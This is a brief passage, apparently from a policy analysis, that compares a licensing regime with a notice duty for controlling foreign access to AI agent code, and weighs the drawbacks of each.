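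These drawbacks depend heavily on the type of rule. A licence requirement with a policy of refusal would have nearly all of them, and would delay foreign access to most agent code by weeks at best. A notice duty would have few of them, and foreign alternatives would undermine it less. Officials could study a new American loop whether or not China had a similar one, and if it did, they might get a better idea of what the Chinese loop could do.
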